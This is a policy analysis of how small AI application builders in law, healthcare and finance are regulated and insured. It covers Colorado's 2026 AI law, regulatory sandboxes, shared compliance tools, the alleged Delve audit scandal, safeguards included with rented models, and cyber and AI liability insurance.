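Colorado has gone further towards rules based on risk. Its 2024 AI Act excused companies with fewer than 50 full-time staff from some of the duties on businesses that use high-risk AI. In May 2026 the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which has no exemption based on headcount or turnover. The new law's duties depend on whether an automated system materially influences a decision about a person's access to education, work, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare or public benefits.

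A two-person company that sells a loan-scoring tool therefore has the same duties as a large one. It has to tell its customers what the tool is for, where it is known to go wrong and how to review its output. It has to describe the training data only as far as it knows it, which is sensible for builders that rent their models. It also has to notify customers of updates that are likely to affect the results. A builder that switched to a cheaper model in an afternoon, as Ben Broca's company did, would probably have to tell its customers. None of this requires much staff, and a careful builder would already have most of the information.

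Most small builders in law, healthcare and finance still fall outside the statute because of what they sell. The 2024 Act covered legal services, but the new one doesn't, and it also mostly excludes tools that only summarise or draft material for a person to review, probably including Winford's meeting notes. It exempts HIPAA-covered clinics, their vendors and FDA-regulated medical devices from nearly all its requirements. The healthcare exemption covers a clinic only if it operates from within Colorado, so a builder whose customer treats Coloradans by video from another state could still have duties under the statute.

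Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can act, and usually must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This grace period helps founders who didn't know about the rule, but gives those who did little reason to comply before they receive a notice. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the law in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

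From 2028 the attorney general must report how many companies the state pursued and how many failed to fix their violations in time. The report will count builders and customers separately but will not break them down by size. Including headcount would have produced some of the first enforcement data on AI builders by size.

Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by Elon Musk's x.AI could delay it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Other state laws, such as New York's and California's rules for frontier developers, apply to companies that train the most powerful models, so they don't cover small application builders.

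### Supervised test schemes

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Under the AI Act, every EU country must have at least one for AI by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. The EU's AI Office may open another, with priority for firms below the 750-staff limit. A firm that follows its agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act during the test, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

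Evaluations of earlier sandboxes have tended to measure funding. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016, for financial technology firms. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found that after entering it, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms that didn't enter, and were 50% more likely to raise any. The result doesn't show whether their customers lost less money to faulty products.

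More funding could improve safety indirectly by giving firms more to lose, but the effect would be small. With 15% more capital, the $1 million builder in the earlier example would save $9,200 a year by testing, up from $8,000. That is still far below the cost of testing.

A regulator could measure safety at little extra cost, since it already supervises the tests. It could record each product's error rate when the product enters the scheme, when it leaves, and a year later. When more firms apply than the regulator can take, it could choose among the suitable ones at random, as California's safety regulator did for some of its inspections. The suitable firms not chosen would be a fair comparison group, provided they agreed to the same tests.

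### How much relief small builders should get

The best argument for relief is that paperwork takes up a larger share of a small company's time. A rule that required 200 hours of paperwork a year would take 5% of all working time in a two-person company, compared with 0.05% in a company of 200. In the small company, some of that time would otherwise go into testing the product. If the paperwork does little for clients, as the privacy professionals in noyb's survey suggested of many risk assessments, the rule could make the small company's product less safe.

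Rules can also keep good products off the market. GAO found a median rise in audit fees of $219,000, and a bill of that size would take 44% of Parley's listed funding. If Parley closed, its customers might go back to working unaided or buy from a larger supplier. In the published tests of legal research tools, larger suppliers were not reliably more accurate.

The evidence that lighter rules help firms start and survive is weaker than supporters of such rules suggest. Studies that GAO reviewed found that companies spent more on research after Congress relaxed the rules in 2012, but GAO could not tell whether more companies went public as a result. The California inspections did no measurable harm to firms' survival. But the firms in both cases were much larger than a typical micro-startup, and a startup with two founders and six months of cash may be more fragile.

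One argument against lighter rules for small firms is that an unrecorded symptom harms a patient just as much when the software comes from a company of four. Clients also can't see that a product is exempt. An American company's annual report has a box showing whether an auditor has checked its controls, and several studies that GAO reviewed found signs that investors pay less for the shares if nobody has. A patient at a clinic that uses an exempt product gets no such notice and no discount. The Canadian injury survey also suggests that letting small firms drop their safety policies would remove part of what makes the careful ones safe.

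The case for relief is strongest for long documents, outside audits of paperwork and duties that take a lawyer to understand. It is weak for testing a product before release, limiting who can read client records and telling customers when a fault appears. Lawmakers can reduce the first group of duties for small builders without excusing them from the second, and both the AI Act and the Colorado law mostly do so.

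If a lawmaker still wants a threshold, the number of people a product affects would reflect the harm better than headcount. It would also be harder to understate than the size of a French firm, because the model provider's bill grows with use and the regulator could use it as a rough check.

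## Shared tools, templates and ready-made compliance

A government or trade body can make a duty cheaper for small builders to meet instead of excusing them from it. It can pay once for a risk checklist, a security policy or a set of tests that thousands of firms can use. As in the earlier example, this makes testing worthwhile for builders with fewer clients, provided they actually run the tests. But a template also makes it easier to produce the document without doing the work. Researchers have found it much easier to count documents and good intentions than to detect a fall in accidents.

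### Safety programmes for small workplaces

Breslin, Kyle and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of Health and Safety in Small Enterprises*, looked for studies of safety programmes in workplaces with up to 100 staff. They started with 5,067 articles, found 23 relevant evaluations and judged only five good enough to use.

| Who took part | Help they received | What improved | What didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
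| 201 Danish farms | Safety audit of 71 practices, written advice, one-day group session | Safety behaviour | Injuries |
| 226 Norwegian garages | Four seminars for managers | Safety procedures, support that workers felt they had | Muscle and joint pain |
| 48 woodworking firms in Minnesota | Visit from a specialist, training and money for equipment, on top of written advice | Knowledge of dust control, readiness to act | Dust in the air, dust-control behaviour |
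| 8 firms in California | Training for safety coordinators, who then trained colleagues | Illnesses, perceived access to protective gear | – |
| 3 press operators at one printing firm | Exhaust inlets beside two presses | Solvent vapour | – |

Three of the five studies measured injuries, illness or pain, and only the Californian one, with 90 employees, found an improvement. Breslin and colleagues therefore rated the evidence on health as insufficient. They rated the evidence on attitudes as moderate, but their rule was generous, because they counted a programme as successful if it improved any one of several measures. The woodworking study measured seven attitudes, so a programme with no effect would have had about a 30% chance of a significant result on at least one of them, if the seven were independent. Two improved, which makes luck a less likely explanation in that case.

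The Danish farms are closest in size to a micro-startup, with five or fewer workers each. After the audit, farmers worked more safely than those who hadn't had one, but their injury rate didn't fall significantly more. Serious accidents are rare on a farm that small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop.

The woodworking study comes closest to testing a template against more expensive help. All 48 firms received written feedback on their ventilation and advice on reducing dust. Half of them also got the specialist's visit, an hour of training and money towards equipment, but the difference in dust reduction between the two groups was not statistically significant. The written advice may have worked as well on its own as with the extra help, or neither may have had much effect.

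The Californian programme worked better in firms with more employees. It relied on one person training the rest, which makes little sense in a company of two.

### A free risk assessment

EU-OSHA launched OiRA (Online interactive Risk Assessment) in 2011 for small firms that can't afford a safety consultant. The owner of a hairdressing salon, for example, opens the version for hairdressers and answers yes or no to a series of statements about the salon. OiRA then produces a report and an action plan. By spring 2024, EU-OSHA counted 354 versions, more than 236,800 registered users and almost 400,000 assessments. That is about 1.7 assessments per user, so few users can have repeated the assessment every year, though many had probably joined recently.

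*Enquête Utilisateurs OiRA* (2024), a survey by the French workplace-safety institute INRS, covered 553 users, 55% of them in firms with fewer than ten staff. Nearly half had used OiRA to write their company's first risk assessment, and 63% had finished in under four hours, or less than $400 at the $100 an hour used earlier for a founder's time.

About 26% of the users said they had fully adopted the measures OiRA recommended, and 59% said they had partly done so. The most common measures were changes to how people worked and new training. If the answers are accurate, the tool led to changes beyond paperwork, though users who answered "partly" may have made only one small change, such as buying a pair of gloves. INRS, which ran the survey, also develops the French versions of the tool. The survey had no comparison group and included only users who chose to reply.

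About 42% of respondents said they did the assessment alone because they knew the risks, yet 87% said OiRA had helped them identify new ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of all respondents gave both answers. EU-OSHA's larger survey included firms that skipped risk assessments because they believed they already knew their hazards, and some of those firms were probably wrong too.

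*Risk assessment using OiRA at European workplaces* (Chowaniec and Wołosik, 2025) draws on interviews with companies and safety consultants in France, Lithuania, Slovenia and Cyprus. Most interviewees assessed risks mainly to satisfy the law. They found OiRA well suited to small workplaces with simple hazards, and some learned of risks they hadn't considered.

Using OiRA didn't always lead to action. EU-OSHA reports in the full study that companies in Lithuania, Slovenia and Cyprus didn't always carry out their plans, and a few consultants expected little follow-up from their clients. In some Slovenian cases only the consultant had access to the tool, so the employer never used it. French firms did more with their plans, and one made each worker responsible for a measure. All the companies in the study were already active on safety, so ordinary users may follow through less.

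A similar tool for AI builders could list the usual failures of a given kind of product, such as an intake assistant failing to ask about allergies, or a drafting tool copying a fact from one client's file into another's. Some OiRA users complained that yes-or-no questions didn't allow nuanced answers. This would matter more for AI, because a builder could truthfully answer yes to "Do you test for invented facts?" after trying five examples.

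### Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials certificate, launched in 2014, covers five kinds of protection: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malware and timely software updates. For the basic certificate, a firm assesses itself, a board member signs the answers and an outside body reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems.

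In DSIT's 2025/2026 survey, 5% of all businesses said they followed the basic Cyber Essentials standard, compared with 12% of small businesses and 35% of large ones. This implies perhaps 3% of micro businesses. DSIT asked whether firms recalled adhering to the standard, so some may have said yes without holding a certificate. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reproduces the scheme's own records for 2022–23, when 0.2% of micro firms, 3.8% of small ones and 30.8% of large ones held certificates. The micro figure is so low partly because it includes people who work alone.

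Far more firms report having the Cyber Essentials controls than hold the certificate. In DSIT's survey, 24% of businesses and 70% of large ones reported controls in all five areas. A more elaborate certificate doesn't guarantee these basic controls. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

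Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Most holders (82%) were confident that the controls protected them, but those without certificates were similarly confident about their own security. Only 8% of holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, and 57% said it was too difficult to tell. Pye Tait did not try to measure whether certified firms suffer fewer attacks, because successful attacks are infrequent and victims may not report them.

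The evidence that the controls work when firms apply them properly is stronger. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation in which the controls dealt with 99% of the weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet, compared with none when the controls were absent. A certified firm may still apply them badly, particularly if nobody tests its systems.

The best outcome data come from insurance. Pye Tait Consulting reports a finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. In the 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK minister put the difference at 92%. Neither figure is broken down by firm size.

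Careful firms may also be more likely to get certified. Suppose careful firms make 2 claims a year per 100 policies and careless firms make 12, and that 95% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified firms are. Certified firms would then make 75% fewer claims (2.5 per 100 policies, compared with 10), even if certification had changed nobody's behaviour. These numbers are invented, but certificate holders told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. Pye Tait considered comparing the same firms before and after certification, which would have dealt with part of this problem, but chose a design that it could finish sooner.

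Low uptake also limits what the scheme can achieve. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, out of more than 5 million eligible. Holders' most common main reason for getting one, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it.

Some small firms pay an outside company to handle security instead of adopting a standard themselves. In DSIT's interviews, organisations with small IT teams valued providers that could monitor their systems around the clock, and some providers also pushed clients to test their defences. Round-the-clock monitoring would suit a two-person AI builder, because two founders can't watch their systems day and night.

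### What comes with a rented model

Application builders already share one large safety tool, the model. The provider trains it to refuse some dangerous requests, monitors for abuse, sets usage rules, and usually filters inputs and outputs. A builder of any size gets all this for the price of the model.

A filter protects clients even if the builder has never thought about it. A usage rule, such as OpenAI's requirement that a licensed professional be involved in legal or medical advice, depends on the builder and its customer to follow it. The provider can't easily see whether a lawyer read Parley's draft before filing it.

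| Risk | What the provider usually supplies | What the builder still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous requests | Refusals and filters | Check that they work in its own product and don't block proper questions |
| Invented or missing facts | A model with a lower general error rate | Test on its own task, with answers that an expert has checked |
| Advice without a professional | Usage rules | Design the product so that a qualified person can review and reject the output |
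| Leaked records | Security on the provider's own systems | Control who can log in, and keep each customer's files separate |
| Disputes about what happened | Records that it may delete after a short time | Keep the input, output, model version and reviewer's decision |

The provider's safeguards can also block legitimate uses. An intake assistant for a clinic has to ask about overdoses and self-harm, and a filter built for the general public may block the conversation. A builder therefore has to test for wrongly blocked questions as well as dangerous answers.

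A builder that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers gets fewer protections. The model still has the refusals from its training, though further training can weaken them, but nobody else filters its output or watches for abuse. Switching to a cheaper model can therefore remove safeguards the builder never knew it had.

Free tools can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI gives developers a free service that flags violent, sexual and self-harm content, and Meta's Llama Guard, which anyone can download, does a similar job. Microsoft's Presidio finds and masks personal details in text. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a program for running tests on AI models, and NVIDIA's garak tries known attacks on them. None of these would by itself detect wrong employment dates in a visa petition.

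To catch that kind of mistake, somebody has to write test cases with correct answers, and writing them costs much more than the software. If a lawyer takes 10 minutes to write each case, 300 cases take 50 hours, or $5,000 at $100 an hour. If the product passes all 300, the builder can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 1%. Ten builders of similar products could share the cases for $500 each. But they could tune their products to pass those cases, so someone other than the builders would have to keep part of the set secret.

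No survey seems to show how many small builders use the free tools. Few of the product managers in Smith and colleagues' survey did adversarial testing, so most of them probably don't use a free program for it. Builders who do use a shared component may still set it up wrongly, as happened in most of the children's apps that used Facebook's. Safeguards that are on by default are likely to reach more small builders.

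### Delve

Compliance automation software connects to a company's cloud and staff accounts, checks settings such as two-factor login, drafts policies and gathers evidence. Startups buy the software mainly because customers ask for a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm is then supposed to examine the evidence and reach its own conclusions. A Type 1 report covers the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The software can reduce the paperwork for both types, but it can't shorten the period a Type 2 report has to cover.

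Delve, a compliance startup backed by Y Combinator and valued at $300 million, advertised unusual speed. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the company in *Delve* of faking evidence and skipping major requirements while telling clients that they had complied in full. The most serious accusation was that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that the audit firms approved the reports without a real examination.

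Delve disputed the accusations and said the reports looked alike because they used standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and had the same typo. WeMoral openly sides with the accuser, so its figure needs some caution.

A template could explain the shared wording and even the typo, because much of a SOC 2 report is standard text, but it would not easily explain identical test results. An auditor who actually checked nearly 500 startups should have found problems at some of them, such as a former contractor who could still log in. The strongest evidence either way would be the auditors' working papers, which should show what they examined at each company and when.

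Y Combinator asked Delve's founders to leave its programme around April 3, 2026, according to *The Delve Scandal* (2026), published on the website of the compliance vendor Captain Compliance. In a leaked message, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, reportedly said that founders had to be able to trust each other. By then Delve faced a separate accusation that it had sold another Y Combinator company's open-source software as its own, so the decision doesn't show that Y Combinator had found the audits to be fake. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Delve's chief operating officer, Selin Kocalar, confirmed that Delve and Y Combinator had "parted ways". Customers including Lovable said they would move to Delve's rivals.

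If the accusations are true, some of the people Delve misled were its own customers. A founder with no security background could have paid for the service in good faith and concluded that their company's data was safe. A false report would be worse than none, because the founder would have less reason to look for faults. Delve's false reports would also affect hundreds of companies at once, as the OpenLoop breach did in telehealth.

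Auditors in this market have weak incentives to be careful, even when everybody is honest. The startup pays for the report and wants it quickly. The hospital or law firm that relies on the report doesn't choose the auditor and often can't tell a careful examination from a careless one.

### Independent checks

Cyber Essentials shares some of this weakness, because firms choose and pay their own assessors. But the Plus version requires the assessor to test the firm's systems, which makes it harder to pass on paperwork alone. A large property company told DSIT that it requires Plus from new suppliers because trained auditors have tested their systems, so "it's not just self-reported". Some insurers have begun to ask for it. In February 2024, about 32% of certified organisations held Plus.

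A trade body or regulator could spread the cost of checking builders' safety tests, as well as the cost of the tools. Suppose a scheme covers 1,000 small builders and tests 50 of them at random each year, at $5,000 per test. That costs $250 per builder. A builder that saves $10,000 by faking its own tests has a 5% chance of getting caught, so faking is profitable unless getting caught would cost it more than $200,000. Many micro-startups couldn't pay a fine that large, though losing the certificate, and the customers who insist on it, might cost as much. Testing 200 builders a year would cost $1,000 per builder and lower that threshold to $50,000.

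The checker would need to test the product as well as the documents. For a drafting tool, that means running it on client files the builder has never seen, having a lawyer mark the results, and repeating at least part of the test after the model changes.

Nobody seems to have compared the same shared tool with and without an independent check, so the evidence for checking is indirect. The Danish farmers changed their behaviour after an outside audit, and injuries fell in California after random inspections. But outside auditors also miss a lot, as they did at many companies that later corrected their accounts. A check is most likely to make shared tools work if the assessor tests the product directly and loses no income by failing it.

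## Insurance as a source of safety practice

A builder with $1 million can't pay for a $10 million harm, but its insurer can. An insurer that has promised to pay has its own reason to want the product tested. It can charge careful firms less, refuse cover to firms without basic safeguards, send an inspector or offer advice. It can also base each firm's premium on that firm's past claims, which insurers call experience rating.

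### What a premium can do

In the earlier example, a product had a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million harm, and testing for $50,000 a year cut the chance to 0.2%. Leaving out the insurer's overheads and profit, a fair premium for full cover is $100,000 without testing and $20,000 with it. A builder that tests would pay $70,000 for testing and insurance together, saving $30,000, provided the insurer can see that it tests. If the insurer can't see this, it has to charge everyone the same, and a builder that tests spends an extra $50,000 without lowering its premium.

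| Builder's assets | No insurance | Full cover, same premium for everyone | Full cover, lower premium for testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | Doesn't test | Doesn't test | Tests |
| $30 million | Tests | Doesn't test | Tests |

The middle column shows what economists call moral hazard. A rich builder that would have tested to protect its own money stops testing when somebody else will cover its losses.

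The poorer builder would buy insurance only if a law or a customer required it. Without insurance, it expects to lose only 1% of its $1 million, or $10,000 a year, which is less than even the $20,000 premium.

The amount of cover matters as well. Suppose a clinic requires its supplier to hold $1 million of insurance. After a $10 million harm, the insurer would pay $1 million and the builder could lose its own $1 million on top. Testing would save $8,000 in premium and $8,000 in the builder's own expected losses, which is far less than it costs. Testing pays for itself only if

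0.8% × (cover + assets) ≥ $50,000,

so the clinic would have to require $5.25 million.

Inspection is another fixed cost, so insurers have little reason to check builders with small policies. If a builder with a $10 million policy falsely says that it tests, the insurer loses $80,000 a year on average, so it is worth spending $5,000 to try out the product. On a $1 million policy, the same lie costs the insurer $8,000 a year, and a $5,000 check would use up most of the savings from catching it.

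### Can insurers replace regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurance can improve safety. They say insurers often know more about risk than regulators or the firms they insure, because insurers see claims from many firms and lose money when they misjudge risk. For example, product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warning labels, and pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills.

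Insurers can also pay for precautions that benefit other people. Car insurers often discount premiums by 20% for a hidden antitheft transmitter. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each transmitter also protects other owners, and drivers would buy too few on their own. An insurer with many legal-software customers would have a similar reason to pay for a shared set of test cases.

Ben-Shahar and Logue also describe a cheap way for insurers to check what customers say. The insurer accepts the answers on the application form, investigates only when somebody makes a claim, and refuses to pay if an important answer was false. This works less well for a builder with few assets. If the insurer refuses to cover a $10 million claim against a builder with $1 million in assets, the builder is no worse off than if it had never bought insurance, apart from the premiums, and the clients bear most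 of the loss.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, think the optimists expect too much. In their view, insurers' checks and conditions mostly limit the extra carelessness that insurance causes. The $30 million builder in the table is an example. It tested before it bought insurance, stopped once it was insured, and tests again when the premium rewards testing.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. It predicts the greatest benefit for catastrophes that hit outsiders, and much less for accidents that hit a firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Small AI builders fall somewhere in between. For example, a lawyer can stop using a drafting tool, but the lawyer's visa client never chose it. The article is mainly about the largest AI developers, and its author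 works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurer.

The sceptics' argument is weaker for the builder with $1 million, which had no financial reason to test even without insurance, so insurance would do little to reduce its care. Insurance could therefore do the most good among the poorest firms, but insurers have the least reason to examine them.

### Experience rating in workers' compensation

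Workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, is a good place to look for effects on small firms because American states require employers to insure. The insurer compares an employer's recent claims with those expected of a similar firm. Under the plan used in most states, as DiDonato (2017), in *Workers' Compensation Experience Rating*, explains, a modest claim raises the premium by roughly

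claim ÷ (E + B),

where E is the employer's expected claims and B is a stabilising amount, called ballast, that stops one accident from swinging the premium too far. In DiDonato's examples, ballast is $40,000 for an employer with $10,000 of expected claims and $50,000 for one with $100,000.

| | Expected claims of $10,000 | Expected claims of $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premium increase after a $10,000 claim | 20% | 6.7% |
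| Share of that claim the employer pays back | about 20% | about 67% |
| Premium increase after a $100,000 claim | 38.5% | 15.7% |
| Share of that claim the employer pays back | about 4% | about 16% |

After an accident, a small employer's premium rises by a larger percentage than a large employer's, but from a much lower base, so the small employer pays back less of what the accident cost.

The plan leaves out the smallest employers, so they pay nothing back. In 2022 a Californian employer needed at least $10,200 of expected claims over three years to qualify, according to *Determining Eligibility*, a guide from the state's rating bureau, WCIRB. The bureau expected eight cents of claims per $100 of pay for clerical staff. At that rate, a company with only office workers would need a payroll of $12.75 million over three years, or about 42 people earning $100,000 a year. A nine-person software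 company would fall far below the threshold.

Leaving out tiny firms makes statistical sense, and the same reasoning would apply to AI builders. In the example, 97% of builders that skip testing would have no claims in three years, compared with 99.4% of those that test, so an insurer could hardly tell from claims alone which builders test. Many micro-startups also don't have a three-year record.

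*Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012) compared small Californian employers that had just become experience rated with similar ones just below the threshold, then about $8,000 of premium a year. It estimated that rating cut injuries and costs by 8% to 16%. The improvement was probably real, because the average cost per claim didn't change, and it should have risen if employers had simply stopped reporting minor injuries. WorkCompCentral, a trade news site, gives a lower figure of 6% to 9% for the RAND study that came out of this work.

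The same researchers checked whether insurers adjusted the prices they charged small employers when they weren't required to. A $10,000 claim in the previous three years raised the price by about 15.6% for employers in the rating plan, but by only about 0.5% for those outside it, even though insurers had the claims data and were free to use it.

The rating bureau's own later study, *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), found that claims fell 17% more at 5,309 newly rated employers than at 2,644 unrated ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also followed employers whose rating had gone from better than average to worse than average, a change that typically added 34 percentage points to the premium. Claims at these employers then fell further than at other rated employers of similar size, by 8% at medium-sized employers,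 5% at large ones and 2% at small ones (payroll below $360,000).

Zhang and colleagues suggest that small employers lack the resources to respond. The incentive is also small. A 34-point increase adds about $2,700 a year for an employer paying $8,000, which wouldn't buy much safety equipment. The weak result for small employers is more believable because the bureau runs the rating plan and has an interest in showing that it works. The study left out computer programming because injuries there are too rare.

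European evidence comes from disability insurance, which covers illness as well as accidents. The Netherlands stopped experience rating for small firms in 2003, initially those with a wage bill below 15 average salaries. *Assessing the Effects of Disability Insurance Experience Rating* (de Groot and Koning, 2016) compared them with large firms, whose rules stayed the same. Over the next two years, about 7% more workers at small firms went onto disability benefits, and 12% fewer came off them. This is the best evidence that a premium can influence firms close to the size of a micro-startup.

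However, de Groot and Koning found no effect when the Dutch government brought experience rating back for small firms in 2008. By then employers had to cover two years of sick pay instead of one, so they already had a strong reason to help people back to work. Experience rating may add little where a firm already bears most of the cost.

In Finland, a firm's own disability record has no effect on its disability insurance premium if its payroll is €1.5 million or less. Above that, the effect grows steadily until the premium depends entirely on the record at €24 million. If this made firms more careful, the relationship between firm size and disability should bend at those two points. Kyyrä and Paukkeri (2018), in *Using a Kinked Policy Rule to Estimate the Effect of Experience Rating*, found no such bend overall. Among men under 50, basing the premium entirely on the firm's record seemed to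 halve the chance of a full disability pension, but the study compared several groups and outcomes, so this one result could be luck. They also suggest that the Finnish system may be too complicated for employers to respond to.

Experience rating can also lead firms to hide harm. Kyyrä and Paukkeri cite a study in which firms cut their costs by disputing workers' claims instead of preventing injuries. Similarly, if every reported error raised an AI builder's premium, its founder might prefer not to look for errors, and the public record of harm would become even thinner.

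Together, the studies suggest that experience rating cuts claims by roughly 5% to 10% where it works, about as much as random inspections did in California, but that it works unreliably for small employers.

### Cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking and data loss is a closer match for AI builders, and no general law requires firms to buy it. In DSIT's survey, 47% of UK businesses had some form of cyber insurance in 2025/2026, including 55% of small businesses and 61% of medium ones. About four in five employers are micro businesses, so these figures imply that around 45% of micro businesses had it. The share of firms with cyber insurance rises with size much more gradually than the share with written policies or staff training. Many small firms may have it only as part of a general business policy.

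Having insurance is weak evidence of good security. Only 24% of businesses in the survey had all five Cyber Essentials controls. Even if all of those businesses were insured, about half of the insured businesses must have lacked at least one control. So insurers can't be requiring all five for cover, unless many firms answered one of the questions incorrectly.

Woods and Moore reached a similar view of the market in their 2019 paper, *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, based on interviews with nine underwriters, the people who decide which risks to insure and at what price, and on several earlier studies. In one of those studies, 45% of the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American regulators ignored the customer's security. Application forms asked only basic questions about technology. Brokers, who usually earn a percentage of the premium, steered customers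 towards the insurers that asked the fewest questions.

Discounts were too small to change behaviour, because most security controls cost far more than they saved in premium. Woods and Moore compare them to student discounts at the cinema, which don't persuade anyone to enrol. Contracts rarely required particular safeguards. In the first case of its kind, an insurer refused to pay Cottage Health System because the health system had left equipment on factory settings and software without updates, contrary to its insurance application.

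The underwriters were more positive about help after an attack, such as lawyers and specialists in handling data breaches. This help could be valuable to a two-person builder, which is unlikely to have a lawyer on call, but it limits the damage from a breach rather than preventing one.

That evidence predates much of the recent growth in ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, report that insurers now often require minimum security standards before they sell a policy. The Geneva Association, whose members are insurance companies, published the report, but it is fairly open about the limits of insurers' influence. Most insurers still struggle to judge a customer's risk because they can't see inside its systems. Customers underuse the prevention services that come with their policies,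 partly because they worry that what they reveal will raise the price.

After interviewing and observing people in the industry, Talesh concludes in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025) that insurers' risk services reassure customers and the public but are largely symbolic. Interviews can't establish that the services prevent no attacks, because a prevented attack leaves little trace. But insurers have claims data that could settle the question, and if firms using the services fared better than similar firms without them, insurers would have good reason to advertise it.

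Claims records are of little help in pricing insurance for small firms. Only 3% of UK businesses suffered a cyber crime other than phishing in the past year, and at that rate the average firm would go about 33 years between such crimes.

### Cover for AI failures in 2026

Ordinary business insurance may not cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, damaged property and claims such as libel. Two builders with otherwise similar policies may therefore have different cover. Some insurers have also written their own exclusions, including W. R. Berkley, an American insurer that drafted a much broader one for professional and directors' liability policies.

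The Verisk exclusions probably matter more to a company like FutureClinic, whose mistakes could injure a patient, than to one like Parley. A refused visa is neither an injury nor damaged property, so a general liability policy would be unlikely to cover it even without the exclusions. Builders in law and finance need professional liability insurance, which covers clients' financial losses from bad work. A similar exclusion in that policy could leave them uninsured for those losses.

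Insurers have good reason to worry about failures that hit many builders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 builders like the one in the example and charges each $100,000 a year, or $100 million in total. If the failures are unrelated, about ten builders fail in a typical year and the premiums cover the claims. If all 1,000 rent the same model and one fault in it causes every failure, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. No single builder can do much about that risk, so a premium that includes it gives the builder little reason to test.

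Other companies have begun to sell the cover that ordinary policies leave out. HSB, part of the reinsurance group Munich Re, offers AI liability insurance for small businesses. It began in 1866, insuring steam boilers and sending engineers to inspect them, and is the kind of insurer Ben-Shahar and Logue have in mind. But an engineer can check a boiler in one visit, while writing test cases for a legal tool takes days of a lawyer's time. On a small policy, that could easily cost more than the premium.

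Armilla, a Canadian company, says it assesses how well an AI product performs before insuring it, and its cover is meant to pay when the product later does much worse. This comes close to the last column of the table, because the insurer measures the product instead of waiting for claims. Builders also have a reason to tell the insurer before switching to a cheaper model, since an unreported change could put their cover at risk. But insurance against decline gives builders less reason to improve a product that was mediocre from the start, unless the price reflects its quality.

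AIUC's standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, gives customers an outside assessment, as a SOC 2 report does, but it also requires tests of how the product behaves. AIUC says assessors repeat these tests at least every three months, which suits products that may switch models, though a bad change could still go unnoticed for weeks. AIUC links certification to insurance, which in principle gives the assessor a better incentive than a SOC 2 auditor has, because whoever pays the claims loses money when a certified product fails. The incentive is weaker if the certifier passes most of the risk to other insurers.

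These are the sellers' own accounts, and the products are too new for claims data to show whether insured builders cause less harm. Prices for companies with fewer than ten staff are hard to find. In the example, full cover and testing together cost $70,000 a year, or 14% of Parley's listed funding, before the insurer adds anything for overheads, profit or the risk of a shared fault.

A founder can find out fairly easily whether an insurer rewards care by asking for one quote with the product's test results and another without them. A supplier can truthfully show proof of $1 million in insurance even if the policy excludes every claim that involves AI, so customers have reason to read the policy itself.
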